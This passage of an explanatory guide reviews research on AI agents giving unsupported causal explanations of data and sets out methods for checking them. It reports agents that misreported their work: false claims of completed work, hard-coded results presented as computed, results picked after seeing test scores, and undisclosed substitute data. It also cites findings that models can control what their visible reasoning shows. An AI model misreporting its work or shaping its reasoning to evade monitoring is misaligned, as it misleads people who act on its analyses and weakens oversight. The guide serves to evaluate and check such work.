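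Some analyses are also better than others. In the example from Hernán and colleagues, adjusting for birthweight makes smoking in pregnancy look protective. If most agents made that adjustment, most of the results would be wrong in the same way. The distribution of results is therefore more useful for finding out which choices matter than for choosing the most common answer.

For the online shop, all twelve results would show that the gain in orders from new customers is significant only when the analyst leaves out the holiday week. The habits of returning customers would not explain why the result depends on leaving out that week.

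## Effects on research and on decisions made from data

A wrong explanation does little harm until someone acts on it. If the manager of the online shop believes returning customers are attached to the old layout, the manager may keep it for them and show the new one only to new customers. A scientist who believes a wrong mechanism may spend a year on experiments that assume it.

### Results that agents gather but do not use

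Scientists limit this kind of damage by testing explanations and dropping those that fail. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI agents do the same, using more than 25,000 runs on tasks in eight domains, such as simulating molecules, planning the synthesis of a compound and mapping a hidden electrical circuit. In one task, an agent had to identify unknown ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and observing colours and precipitates. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

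The researchers then took a sample of the runs and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in each written record, or trace, such as hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence and changes of belief. In 68% of traces, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. Agents revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in 26% of traces, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%.

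The labels seem reliable, since on 25 traces people agreed with the model's labels 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. The percentages are harder to interpret. The 68% is the share of traces in which an agent ignored a result, not the share of results that agents ignored. An agent may also have used a result without writing that it did. The 26% does not mean that agents failed to revise in the other 74% of traces, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no contradiction to respond to.

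Agents ignored results most often (82% of traces) in routine work such as running a simulation, where they also performed best and an unused result might not matter. The rate was lower (60%) in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, but it is more worrying there because an agent that ignores a contradictory result can keep a wrong explanation to the end. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the software connecting the model to its tools accounted for 1.5%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

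### A right result with a wrong mechanism

An agent can also reach a useful result and explain it wrongly. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026), agents analysed simulated flashes of light in a detector and looked for a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by when the light arrived. The agent that rejected a false claim about electrons and then contradicted its own tables came from this study. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other models, the result held on the agent's own data, but the agent defended it with a mechanism that the data contradicted or a generalisation that the data did not support.

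Three of these agents calculated what share of each flash's light arrived in roughly the first quarter of its duration. At a distance of 10 metres, the average was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents took this to mean that electrons produce a sharper burst at the start. But Eulig found that the share arriving in the first nanosecond was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, so muons had the sharper burst. Electrons produce more light in total, including a few late arrivals that lengthen the flash, so a larger share of the light falls within its first quarter.

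At 25 metres, the agents' measure gave 0.51 for both particles, so it no longer distinguished them. A physicist who believed the explanation would have had no reason to expect this. The mistake would have made no difference at 10 metres, where the measure worked. Similarly, a shop that misunderstands why a promotion succeeded may not lose money until it repeats the promotion in another city.

### Papers written by agents

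*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on writing follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. For each, one of the paper's authors proposed a research direction that nobody had published and helped set the requirements. GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of late 2026, judged each of the 135 resulting papers four times. None met all the requirements, and 114 failed the integrity check, which includes whether the paper describes the work truthfully.

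| Defect | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Data reserved for the final test used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the method used as a baseline | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

A paper can have several of these defects. The category closest to unsupported interpretation is "misleading comparisons or conclusions", which affected 21 papers, or 18% of those that failed. This category also includes unfair comparisons, so the figure is not a count of confabulated mechanisms. Of all 135 papers, 104 (including some of those 21) fell short of the scientists' requirements for analysis or explanation, but a paper could fall short by explaining too little.

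GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote none of the 21 papers, and they were the only models to pass the integrity check on any paper. GPT-6 Astra judged all the papers, including its own, but that would not explain the good results of Claude Opus 5.5.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Such a number could lead a reader to credit a new method with a gain it did not produce. A check that searched the files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones.

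Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a second model judge 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many as the official judge did, so the figure of 114 would probably be lower with a different judge.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents began with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results. The researchers read all the code the agents committed and found no significant attempt to earn a high score with an unsupported claim. Two cases are too few to show how often agents abandon marketable claims.

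### Research written to order

*PseudoBench* (2026) measures how readily agents build a scientific case for pseudoscientific claims. The researchers collected 200 such claims, including one about a perpetual motion machine, along with the supposed evidence for each. They asked seven agent systems to research each claim and write a paper supporting it. One system, Claude Code, ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the other six ran on GPT-5.4. The systems averaged between 3.5 and 14 minutes per paper, and each refused outright at most 4% of the time.

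The main result is a "resistance" score, which was at most 27.4 out of 100. The formula is

Resistance = 100 − (Q + A + P)/3

where Q is the quality of the paper, A is how closely it keeps to the claim, and P is how persuasively it presents the claim as science. Including Q makes the score hard to interpret. An excellent paper showing that the machine cannot work would have a Q of 100 and an A and P of 0, so its resistance would be only 67. The share of papers that dropped or rejected the claim is easier to understand. It ranged from 1.5% to 13.4%.

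The request for support explains much of this. When the researchers gave Codex neutral instructions, the share of its papers that dropped or rejected the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%. The researchers counted the other 51.5% as supporting pseudoscience, but some of those papers may have weakened the claim without abandoning it.

Agents stuck more closely to claims about physics, engineering and earth science (about 86 out of 100) than to claims about mathematics or mysticism (about 74). The researchers suggest that a calculation can directly refute a mathematical claim, while a physical claim comes with familiar formulas and models but often can't be refuted quickly. Explanations of business data are often hard to refute quickly too.

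### How a causal story changes a decision

People who receive a false causal story can act on it even when the data in front of them show that it is false. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, tested this with small datasets about a choice (blue or green), a symbol and an outcome (on or off). In one dataset, these four combinations were equally common:

| Choice | Symbol | Outcome |
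|---|---|---|
| Blue | Present | On |
| Blue | Absent | Off |
| Green | Absent | On |
| Green | Absent | Off |

The outcome was "on" half the time with either colour, so the choice did not affect it. Participants decided how often to choose blue. They earned a dollar if the outcome was "on" and lost more money the further they moved from an even split, so the best decision was to choose blue half the time.

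Some participants then read advice that the symbol appears only with blue and that the outcome is always "on" when it appears, so they should choose blue more often. Both observations are true, but they suggest a false mechanism, in which blue produces the symbol and the symbol produces the outcome. Someone who believed this would calculate

P(on | blue) = P(symbol | blue) × P(on | symbol) + P(no symbol | blue) × P(on | no symbol)
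= 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The true probability is 1/2. The mistake is in the last term. Without the symbol, the outcome is "on" a third of the time overall but never when the choice is blue.

Another story, based on the same data, favoured green. Among 1,527 online participants, those who read the story favouring blue chose it 18 percentage points more often on average than those who read the story favouring green. The results were similar for 103 university students in a laboratory. Charles and Kendall also tried a dataset in which blue cut the chance of a good outcome from 2/3 to 1/3. Many people who read the story favouring blue still chose blue more than half the time. An earlier version of the experiment, about a manager's action, an employee's action and a firm's profits, gave very similar results.

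It is less clear how much the explanation added to the advice, because the bare recommendation to choose blue more often than green had nearly as much effect as the full story. Charles and Kendall think the recommendation prompted people to work out the same false mechanism for themselves. The recommendation had a larger effect in the dataset above than in one without the pattern, which supports their view, but the difference was only 5 percentage points.

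Participants who saw two competing stories tended to make choices that fell between the choices each story produced alone. A manager who hears only that Region 14 is short of staff has no second story to moderate the first. But people wrote all the stories in this experiment, so it does not show whether stories written by a model would be more or less persuasive.

### After the evidence is withdrawn

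People may keep a belief even after the data behind it is corrected. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), the psychologists Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people case histories of two firefighters. Some participants read cases suggesting that people who take risks make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting the opposite. The researchers then revealed that the cases were invented. Participants still tended to believe in the relationship their cases had suggested, especially if they had written an explanation of it.

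One reason may be that the explanation makes sense without the cases. Someone who has thought of a reason why a bold firefighter would do well can still find it convincing after learning that the firefighter never existed. Similarly, a manager who learns that 79 sign-ups was an ordinary low week may still believe that the Region 14 team is short of staff. The participants wrote their own explanations, though, and reading one from a model might have a weaker effect.

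### Whether readers notice

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in a model's analyses of 27 weeks of sales data. They offered the best performers a bonus and warned participants in every task that the AI often made mistakes. In one task, the model had to explain why sales had suddenly peaked on certain dates. Its answer did not account for holidays, and most participants missed this, although noticing it required no technical knowledge.

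Participants were better at noticing faulty logic than at noticing what an analysis had left out. This is a problem for causal explanations, because their main fault is often that they omit an alternative explanation. In a second survey of 18 professionals, Virk and Liu set out the model's method in clear steps and, for half of the tasks, listed two alternatives to each step. On both "why" tasks, participants found the most flaws when they saw alternatives. But the alternatives did not point to those flaws, and on some other tasks they seemed to hinder participants.

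Experiments on other kinds of AI advice give mixed results. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where people made the right choice and then received a wrong suggestion from an AI. Participants without AI experience switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time when the suggestion came with a written explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Explanations from a language model made them faster but less accurate, because they relied on the model too much. Relevant passages from the document made them faster without reducing their accuracy. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a model's written analysis did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on AI.

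None of these three experiments was about causes of trends, so they are only indirect evidence. Access to the code may not help every reader. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study of 22 analysts in which those comfortable with code examined it directly. Others preferred the written explanation, or went back to the original data when unsure. The written explanation is the worst place to check whether a cause is supported, because it is where the model states the cause.

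### Harm that looks like success

There seems to be no reliable count of bad decisions that followed from an AI's invented explanation of data. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three language models to label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database by whether people had relied on an AI system without checking it adequately. The labels cover every kind of AI system and do not single out explanations. The requests for p-hacking at Meta come from real business use, but Daley and colleagues do not say what decisions followed.

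Such harm would be hard to count even with good records, because a wrong explanation can appear to be confirmed. Suppose the manager of Region 14 believes the team is short-staffed and hires someone. The best forecast for the next week was 100 sign-ups anyway, so the figure will probably recover and the manager will credit the new employee. A doctor who changes a patient's treatment after one unusually bad test result could be misled in the same way. Nobody would report either case as an AI failure, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that the problem is rare.

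### When a guess is worth having

An unsupported explanation can still be useful as a suggestion. The computational biologist Thomas Burger argues in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (2026) that a hallucinated hypothesis may waste time and money if researchers test it, but is no worse than a person's mistaken hunch. The danger is greater when researchers use generated data in place of measurements, because an error can then enter the evidence. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) quotes Burger as saying that a hallucination might lead to a discovery, as laboratory accidents have.

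People in a company can also treat a guess as evidence if the manager of Region 14 copies it into the quarterly report as fact and the next analyst relies on it.

A guess is worth testing if the test costs less than the expected saving. If an explanation has a 5% chance of being right and knowing the cause would save $10,000, it is worth spending up to 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 on testing it. Looking up a log of enquiries costs far less. Hiring someone because of the same untested explanation would be a mistake 19 times out of 20.

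Free conjecture is safest in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true however the idea arose, provided that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. A model can therefore make a thousand bad attempts and waste only computing time, because the program accepts only valid proofs.

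Tests on data are less strict, so generating more guesses lets more false ones pass. Suppose a fall in sales has one real cause, and an analyst tests each proposed cause at the 0.05 level. With five candidates, including the real one, an average of 0.2 false ones will pass. With 100 candidates, about five false ones will pass. A model that produces 100 explanations in a minute is more likely to include the real cause, but the analyst then needs a stricter test.

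The quality of the guesses matters too. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tests how well agents propose mechanisms to explain data from processes the researchers control, and reports substantial room for improvement.

### Compared with human analysts

A company that stops asking models why sales fell will ask people instead, and people also invent causes. Charles and Kendall had participants study a dataset and write advice for others. Roughly half of the advice asserted a false causal relationship, and it misled people who received it. In the dataset with the symbol, half of the online participants already favoured blue before receiving a story.

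Research published by people also contains many errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. That check differs from the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, so comparing their results does not show whether people or agents are more careful. The 68% of traces with ignored evidence also do not show that agents reason worse than scientists, because Ríos-García and colleagues did not label scientists' work on the same tasks.

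The claim that fluent writing makes models more dangerous is mostly an assumption. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts could not tell better than chance whether a model, a person or a person with a model's help had written them. A model's prose can therefore pass for a person's, but that does not mean it is more convincing. To find out, researchers would have to give readers the same unsupported cause as explained by a model and by a human analyst.

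There is better evidence that speed changes the risk. The agents in *PseudoBench* wrote a complete paper in minutes, while a person who wanted 200 papers supporting false claims would need years or a large staff. Checking has not sped up as much. The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built to trace numbers to their sources could certify only about a quarter of the claims they evaluated, and a person had to examine the rest.

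Widespread use of the same model could also spread the same mistake. Three of Eulig's agents independently chose the same flawed measure and explained it in the same way. A manager might reasonably take such agreement among three human analysts as confirmation, but it is much weaker confirmation when it comes from three copies of one model, because they share the same training. How often this happens outside one physics task is unknown, and AI analysts given the same data about television news reached conflicting results.

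## How to check an explanation against the data

Anyone given an explanation of a trend can check the description first, then the role of chance, then the cause, and finally the mechanism. This order saves work. If ordinary variation accounts for Region 14's 79 sign-ups, nobody needs to investigate how a competitor could have taken its customers.

### Rerunning the numbers

You can check a description by tracing every number in the report to the code that produced it and rerunning that code on the original data. A claim such as "Sign-ups fell to 79" should lead to one file, one line of code and one output. Finding the number somewhere in the agent's files is not enough, because most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

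*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a system that reanalyses published studies. One agent must reproduce a study's headline numbers before any agent tries an alternative analysis. Later, a separate agent checks the new code against the agreed definitions and the raw data, and sorts problems by severity. In one case, it found that another agent had used an invalid shuffling procedure and called it a randomization test.

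Rerunning the code would not have revealed that mistake, because the code worked. Miao and colleagues trained a small model, Fisher-R1, to choose and run statistical tests, then examined the 213 of 425 tasks it failed. In 78 of them it specified the wrong model or design, and in 65 it mishandled flawed data, such as extreme values. They found no failure in which only the p-value calculation was wrong. A rerun would therefore have reproduced most of these wrong answers.

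For Region 14, a rerun would confirm the figure of 79. Counting the days in the file would also help, since a missing Sunday could produce a fall that had nothing to do with customers.

### Comparing with data that contain no effect

A permutation test compares a result with the results from shuffling the labels on the same data. Suppose sales changed by −9%, −7% and −6% at three shops near a new competitor, and by −4%, +1% and +2% at three others. There are 20 ways to choose three shops out of six, and the three near the competitor have the largest average fall of any choice. If the competitor made no difference and any three shops were equally likely to be near it, the nearby shops would have the largest fall one time in 20, so p = 0.05.

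Larger datasets have too many arrangements to list, so a computer tries a random sample of them:

p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of shuffles and b is the number that gave a result at least as extreme as the real one. With 999 shuffles and b = 8, p is 0.009. Adding one prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

The comparison has to select results the same way the manager did. The manager noticed Region 14 because it was the lowest of twenty, so the right comparison is with the lowest region in other weeks. In about 30% of weeks when nothing unusual has happened, the lowest region will have 79 sign-ups or fewer. The manager can check this without assuming a normal distribution, by counting the weeks in the past year when the lowest region had 79 or fewer. If nothing unusual happened that year, the count should be about 16 out of 52.

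In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) used random genes in a similar way to check three hypotheses from KOSMOS, an AI system that reads research, analyses data and proposes discoveries. One hypothesis was that the average activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer will return after treatment. In 248 patients, a standard test supported this (p = 0.007).

They then computed the same score from 5,000 random sets of 12 genes. KOSMOS's genes ranked patients by risk better than 98% of the random sets did, but 37% of the random sets had at least as large a hazard ratio, a measure of how strongly the score is linked to recurrence. Many genes reflect how fast cells are dividing, so a random set can also predict recurrence. The standard test could therefore show that the 12 genes were linked to recurrence without showing that they differed from a random set.

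The other two results are less certain than Nusrat and Nusrat suggest. They count one as well supported because the activity of the gene CDO1 correlated with part of the radiation response more strongly than that of 99.6% of random genes. But they tested it on the same 16 cell lines that KOSMOS had analysed. If KOSMOS found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes, some gene was bound to correlate that strongly by chance, just as one of twenty regions is bound to be lowest.

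They call the remaining hypothesis refuted, but "inconclusive" would be more accurate because they had only four cell lines to test it on. With four points, even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of 0.083, so the standard test could not have supported the hypothesis.

Shuffled data can also test an AI analyst. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2-Codex answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets, 100 times with the real data and 100 times with every column shuffled. The runs included changes that should not affect the answer, such as renamed columns or a user who expected a "yes". To pass, the agent's average answer on the real data had to be reliably above 50 on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes), and its answers on real and shuffled data had to overlap by less than 0.2:

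Overlap = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

Here f and g are the distributions of the agent's answers on the real and shuffled data. An overlap of 1 means the agent answers shuffled data exactly as it answers real data.

Five datasets passed both tests, five failed both, and one, on student-to-teacher ratios in schools, passed only the first. Its average answer was 55.8, a weak "yes", but its overlap was 0.28. For the five that failed both, the agent's average answer was "no", which may be correct, so failing the tests does not necessarily mean that the agent was wrong. But someone who ran the agent only once could have received a "yes" for any of the 11 datasets. Most classifications settled within five runs, but the three most ambiguous needed far more.

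A viewer's eye can replace a statistical test for charts. Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed this in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (2009), and the best-known method is the line-up. As *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) describes it, someone hides the real chart among others drawn from random data, and a person who has not seen the data picks the one that looks most different. If the real chart contains no pattern, that person has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it from 20 charts.

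*The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024) describes a line-up of one real map and 24 maps with the values shuffled between states. A viewer who picks the real map has found a pattern with p = 1/25 = 0.04. The paper also cites experiments in which people using line-ups were good at detecting real effects. More viewers make the test stronger. If two out of three people independently pick the real chart out of 20, the probability of at least two doing so by chance is about 0.7%.

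To make a line-up for Region 14, the manager could draw 19 more charts, each showing random sign-up counts for twenty regions, with an average of 100. The viewer must be someone other than the manager, who has already seen the real chart. A fresh viewer would have little reason to pick it, because its lowest bar is ordinary for charts like these. The random charts must also share any ordinary pattern in the real data. If sales rise every December, for example, shuffling the months will make the real chart stand out even when nothing new has happened.

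None of these methods can rule out a confounder. If a bypass took trade from the shops near the competitor, those shops' sales would still stand out from the shuffled data.

### Testing the cause

A causal diagram shows the assumptions behind a causal claim. The analyst writes down the relevant factors and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the shop whose sales fell, one arrow runs from the competitor to the number of customers and another from the number of customers to sales. If a bypass could have attracted the competitor and also taken passing trade, the diagram needs arrows from the bypass to both the competitor and sales.

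This diagram shows that the analyst should adjust for the bypass but not for the number of customers, because losing customers is how the competitor would reduce sales. The data can't prove that the diagram is complete, but a colleague who knows the town can spot a missing arrow more easily than a missing cause in a paragraph of fluent prose.

A negative control is a comparison in which the supposed cause could not have had an effect but the confounders could. Suppose the competitor sells only food, while the old shop sells food and handles parcels. If the parcel business fell as much as food sales, the bypass becomes a better explanation than the competitor. The test is not perfect, because customers who buy their food elsewhere may also stop bringing in their parcels.

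To test a placebo date, the analyst repeats the analysis as if the cause had arrived at a different time. If a competitor opened in June, the analyst could run the same calculation for March, April and May. If it finds equally large falls in those months, the analysis gives no reason to blame the opening.

Research on flu vaccines provides an example of such a check. In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), Jackson and colleagues compared deaths among vaccinated and unvaccinated people in a group of 72,527 Americans aged 65 or over. Vaccinated people were 44% less likely to die during the flu season. But they were 61% less likely to die before the season began, when there was little flu for the vaccine to prevent. The people who got vaccinated must have been healthier to begin with. The simple comparison therefore could not measure how well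 the vaccine worked, though the vaccine may still have been effective.

Passing these checks does not prove a cause, since a confounder might affect sales but not parcels, or might arrive in the same month as the competitor. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that only experiments can establish the cause, and that further analysis of the same data mostly adds plausible stories. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855 respectively.

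The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent estimated that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D. In the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent ran a less precise analysis and reported the result as no evidence of a link. Neither analysis could show whether vitamin D affects mood, since people with depression may spend less time in the sun and so have less vitamin D.

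Fa and Culjak are right that an experiment is the strongest test, but Jackson and colleagues used existing records to expose a serious bias. An experiment also may not address the manager's question. If the company added staff in ten randomly chosen regions, it would learn whether extra staff increase sign-ups, but not whether a shortage caused Region 14's bad week.

### Testing the mechanism

Testing a mechanism requires a prediction that other explanations don't make, and data that wasn't used to come up with the mechanism. If the competitor in Region 14 has lowered the weekly average from 100 to 80, next week's figure should be about 80, but if the drop was due to chance, it should be about 100.

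The manager should choose the dividing line before seeing the figure. With a line at 90 and a standard deviation of 10, one week's result will point to the wrong explanation 16% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a four-week average. The test loses its value if the manager hires someone in the meantime.

A smaller effect takes much longer to detect. If the competitor lowered the average only to 95, the manager would need 64 weeks to reach the same error rate of 2.3%. An analyst who concluded from four weeks of data that the competitor had no effect would be claiming too much. In *VERITAS* (2026), agents that test hypotheses about medical images calculate before a test whether there are enough patients to detect a difference of a given size. This helps to distinguish the absence of an effect from a sample too small to show one.

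The log of enquiries can distinguish the competitor from a lasting staff shortage, because only the competitor would reduce enquiries. Next week's sign-ups would be low in either case. The log could also test a cause that lasted only a week, such as an employee's illness, which would still be possible if sign-ups returned to 100.

*EvalRx* (2026) describes a system that applies similar rules when it looks for the causes of AI models' errors. Before running a test, the system fixes the method, the expected direction and the smallest effect that counts. Its verdict can be "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive", and it distinguishes between evidence from naturally occurring associations and evidence produced by changing something. Such rules are far from standard. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, lists the steps that current systems most often omit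 as power analysis (calculating whether there are enough data), registering the main comparison in advance and disclosing every test.

### Agents that test hypotheses

Agents can also do some of this testing. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. One agent reads a hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and proposes something measurable that should follow from it. This agent sees only the names and descriptions of the data columns, so it can't pick a test by checking which one gives a good result. A language model then judges whether the test is relevant, and a second agent writes the code to run it and calculates a p-value.

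POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

If the hypothesis is false and the tests are valid, each e-value averages at most 1, so the probability that their product ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. This limit holds even if the system keeps testing until it gets a favorable result, whereas repeated p-values don't limit false positives in this way.

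In the ZAP70 example, the first test gave p = 1.0 and an e-value of 0.5, which corresponds to κ = 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and POPPER seems to have counted it as p = 1, judging by the reported final product. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled the columns of the data so that every hypothesis was false. The target false positive rate was 10%.

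| Version | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | False positives, interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Combining p-values by Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | not reported |

POPPER accepted between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians had similar error rates on the interleukin-2 hypotheses but took almost ten times as long. Nine people may be too few to detect a real difference in error rates.

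A false positive rate of 10% can still leave many mistakes among the accepted hypotheses. If 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, a system with these rates will accept about 6 of the true ones and 9 of the 90 false ones, so 60% of the accepted hypotheses will be false. This percentage is called the false discovery rate, and Huang and colleagues say a future version could control it. A later paper, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), uses this kind of control.

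The measured error rates also don't cover confounding, because shuffling removes every relationship in the data. An explanation that gives the wrong cause for a real correlation could pass all of POPPER's tests. Fa and Culjak point to one of POPPER's published mistakes, in which an agent found a real statistical association in one type of blood cell and wrongly took it as evidence that the gene regulated the process in question.

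POPPER is designed to refute the claim that there is no effect, not the hypothesis itself. If the evidence is too weak to do this, the hypothesis remains unproven. To refute the competitor story, an agent would have to look for evidence against it, such as a steady number of enquiries.

### Checking logs and code

A reader who has only the finished report can't see which tests the agent ran but left out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four flaws that a finished report can hide, testing two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task about sequences of coloured shapes so that neither system could have seen it in training.

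1. Choosing convenient benchmarks (standard test problems): Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of its selections. When the prompt included the best previous scores, The AI Scientist v2's share of choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.
2. Leaking test data into training: neither system did this. But both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented set, and their papers did not always disclose it. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on tests where errors planted in the labels should have limited it to 80%.
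3. Reporting only the favourable measure: there was no sign of this, although Agent Laboratory's choice of measure depended on the order in which the prompt listed them.
4. Selecting results after seeing the test scores: both systems did this. When the researchers reversed the test scores of five candidate projects, The AI Scientist v2 chose the one with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, compared with never before the change.

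They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for these flaws in research projects, half of which contained the flaw in question.

| What the model could read | Correct verdicts | Flaws detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped most with leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. But the researchers planted some of the flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, and naturally occurring flaws may be harder to find. The study also had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how much logs and code would help a person.

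False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where fewer projects may have a given flaw. If 10 of 100 projects had the flaw, the model would flag about 8 of them, along with 27 sound projects. A person could use its warnings to decide where to look first, but not to settle whether a project was flawed.

Other LLM judges (language models that grade the work of other models) have similar limits. POPPER's relevance judge rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while people approved 77%. In the experiment with shuffled columns, a supervising agent read each analysis and predicted how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual rate at 0.34 on real data but only 0.18 on shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

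A model's written reasoning is also weaker evidence than a log of the commands it ran. If the model tried six date ranges, the log shows all six, whatever the model later wrote about them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The reasoning is still worth reading for leads, such as a doubt about the data that the final report leaves out, but a lack of doubts is not evidence that the analysis was sound.

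### When restraint goes too far

A model that labels every change random will never invent a cause, but it will miss real ones. *DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, AgentPoirot, that detected a sharp fall in sales in northern China in early February and labeled it random variance. The fall coincided with the Spring Festival, a national holiday when many businesses close. Someone who accepted the agent's answer might order too much stock the following year.

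This is one anecdote from the makers of a rival system, and a matching date does not prove that the holiday was the cause. But the idea is easy to test because the holiday's date changes each year. It fell on 10 February in 2024 and 29 January in 2025, so if it caused the low sales, the low weeks should have moved with it, whereas an effect of cold weather would not have. Sales should also have fallen in southern China. If they didn't, the holiday alone can't explain the fall in the north.

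Prior knowledge helps suggest what to test. DataSage can search the web for such background. Without this feature, its score for matching the reference findings in a business benchmark fell from 0.353 to 0.332. The difference is small, and the score doesn't measure whether a proposed cause is true.

Strict statistical thresholds have a similar drawback. For Region 14, the Bonferroni threshold for a fall was 69 sign-ups. If a competitor had lowered the average to 80, a single week would reach that threshold only about 14% of the time. Waiting four weeks and applying an equally strict test to their average would detect the change about 84% of the time.

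"Random variance" is an explanation and needs evidence like any other. For Region 14, the evidence is that the lowest of twenty regions often has a week this bad. Without such a comparison, the agent should say it does not know why sales fell and name the most useful thing to check next.

### With only the AI's report

1. Separate what the report says happened from what it says caused it. Check whether the totals add up and whether any value is impossible, such as a night's sleep of more than 24 hours.
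2. Find out how many regions, periods and measures the AI looked at before it chose this result. If the report doesn't say, treat its p-values as weak evidence.
3. Look for the comparison behind each cause. "Sales fell after the competitor opened" needs similar shops with no new competitor, or at least the same shop in earlier years.
4. Write down one rival explanation and a future figure on which the two disagree. Choose the dividing line and the date before the figure arrives.
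5. Ask for the data, code and logs before making an expensive decision. Until then, use the proposed cause only as a suggestion of what to investigate.

### With the data and code

1. Run the code from the original file in a fresh session, and match every number in the report to its output. Check for missing days, duplicate rows and changed definitions.
2. Read the log for analyses that the report leaves out, and run the other defensible ones.
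3. Shuffle the labels and give the data back to the AI with the same question. Do this at least five times, and do the same with the real data. If the answers look alike, discard the explanation.
4. Remove or reverse the evidence for the conclusion and see whether the answer changes.
5. Draw the causal diagram, then try a placebo date and an outcome that the supposed cause could not have affected.
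6. Test the mechanism on records that the AI has not seen, such as the enquiry log or next month's figures. Record the result as supported, refuted or inconclusive.
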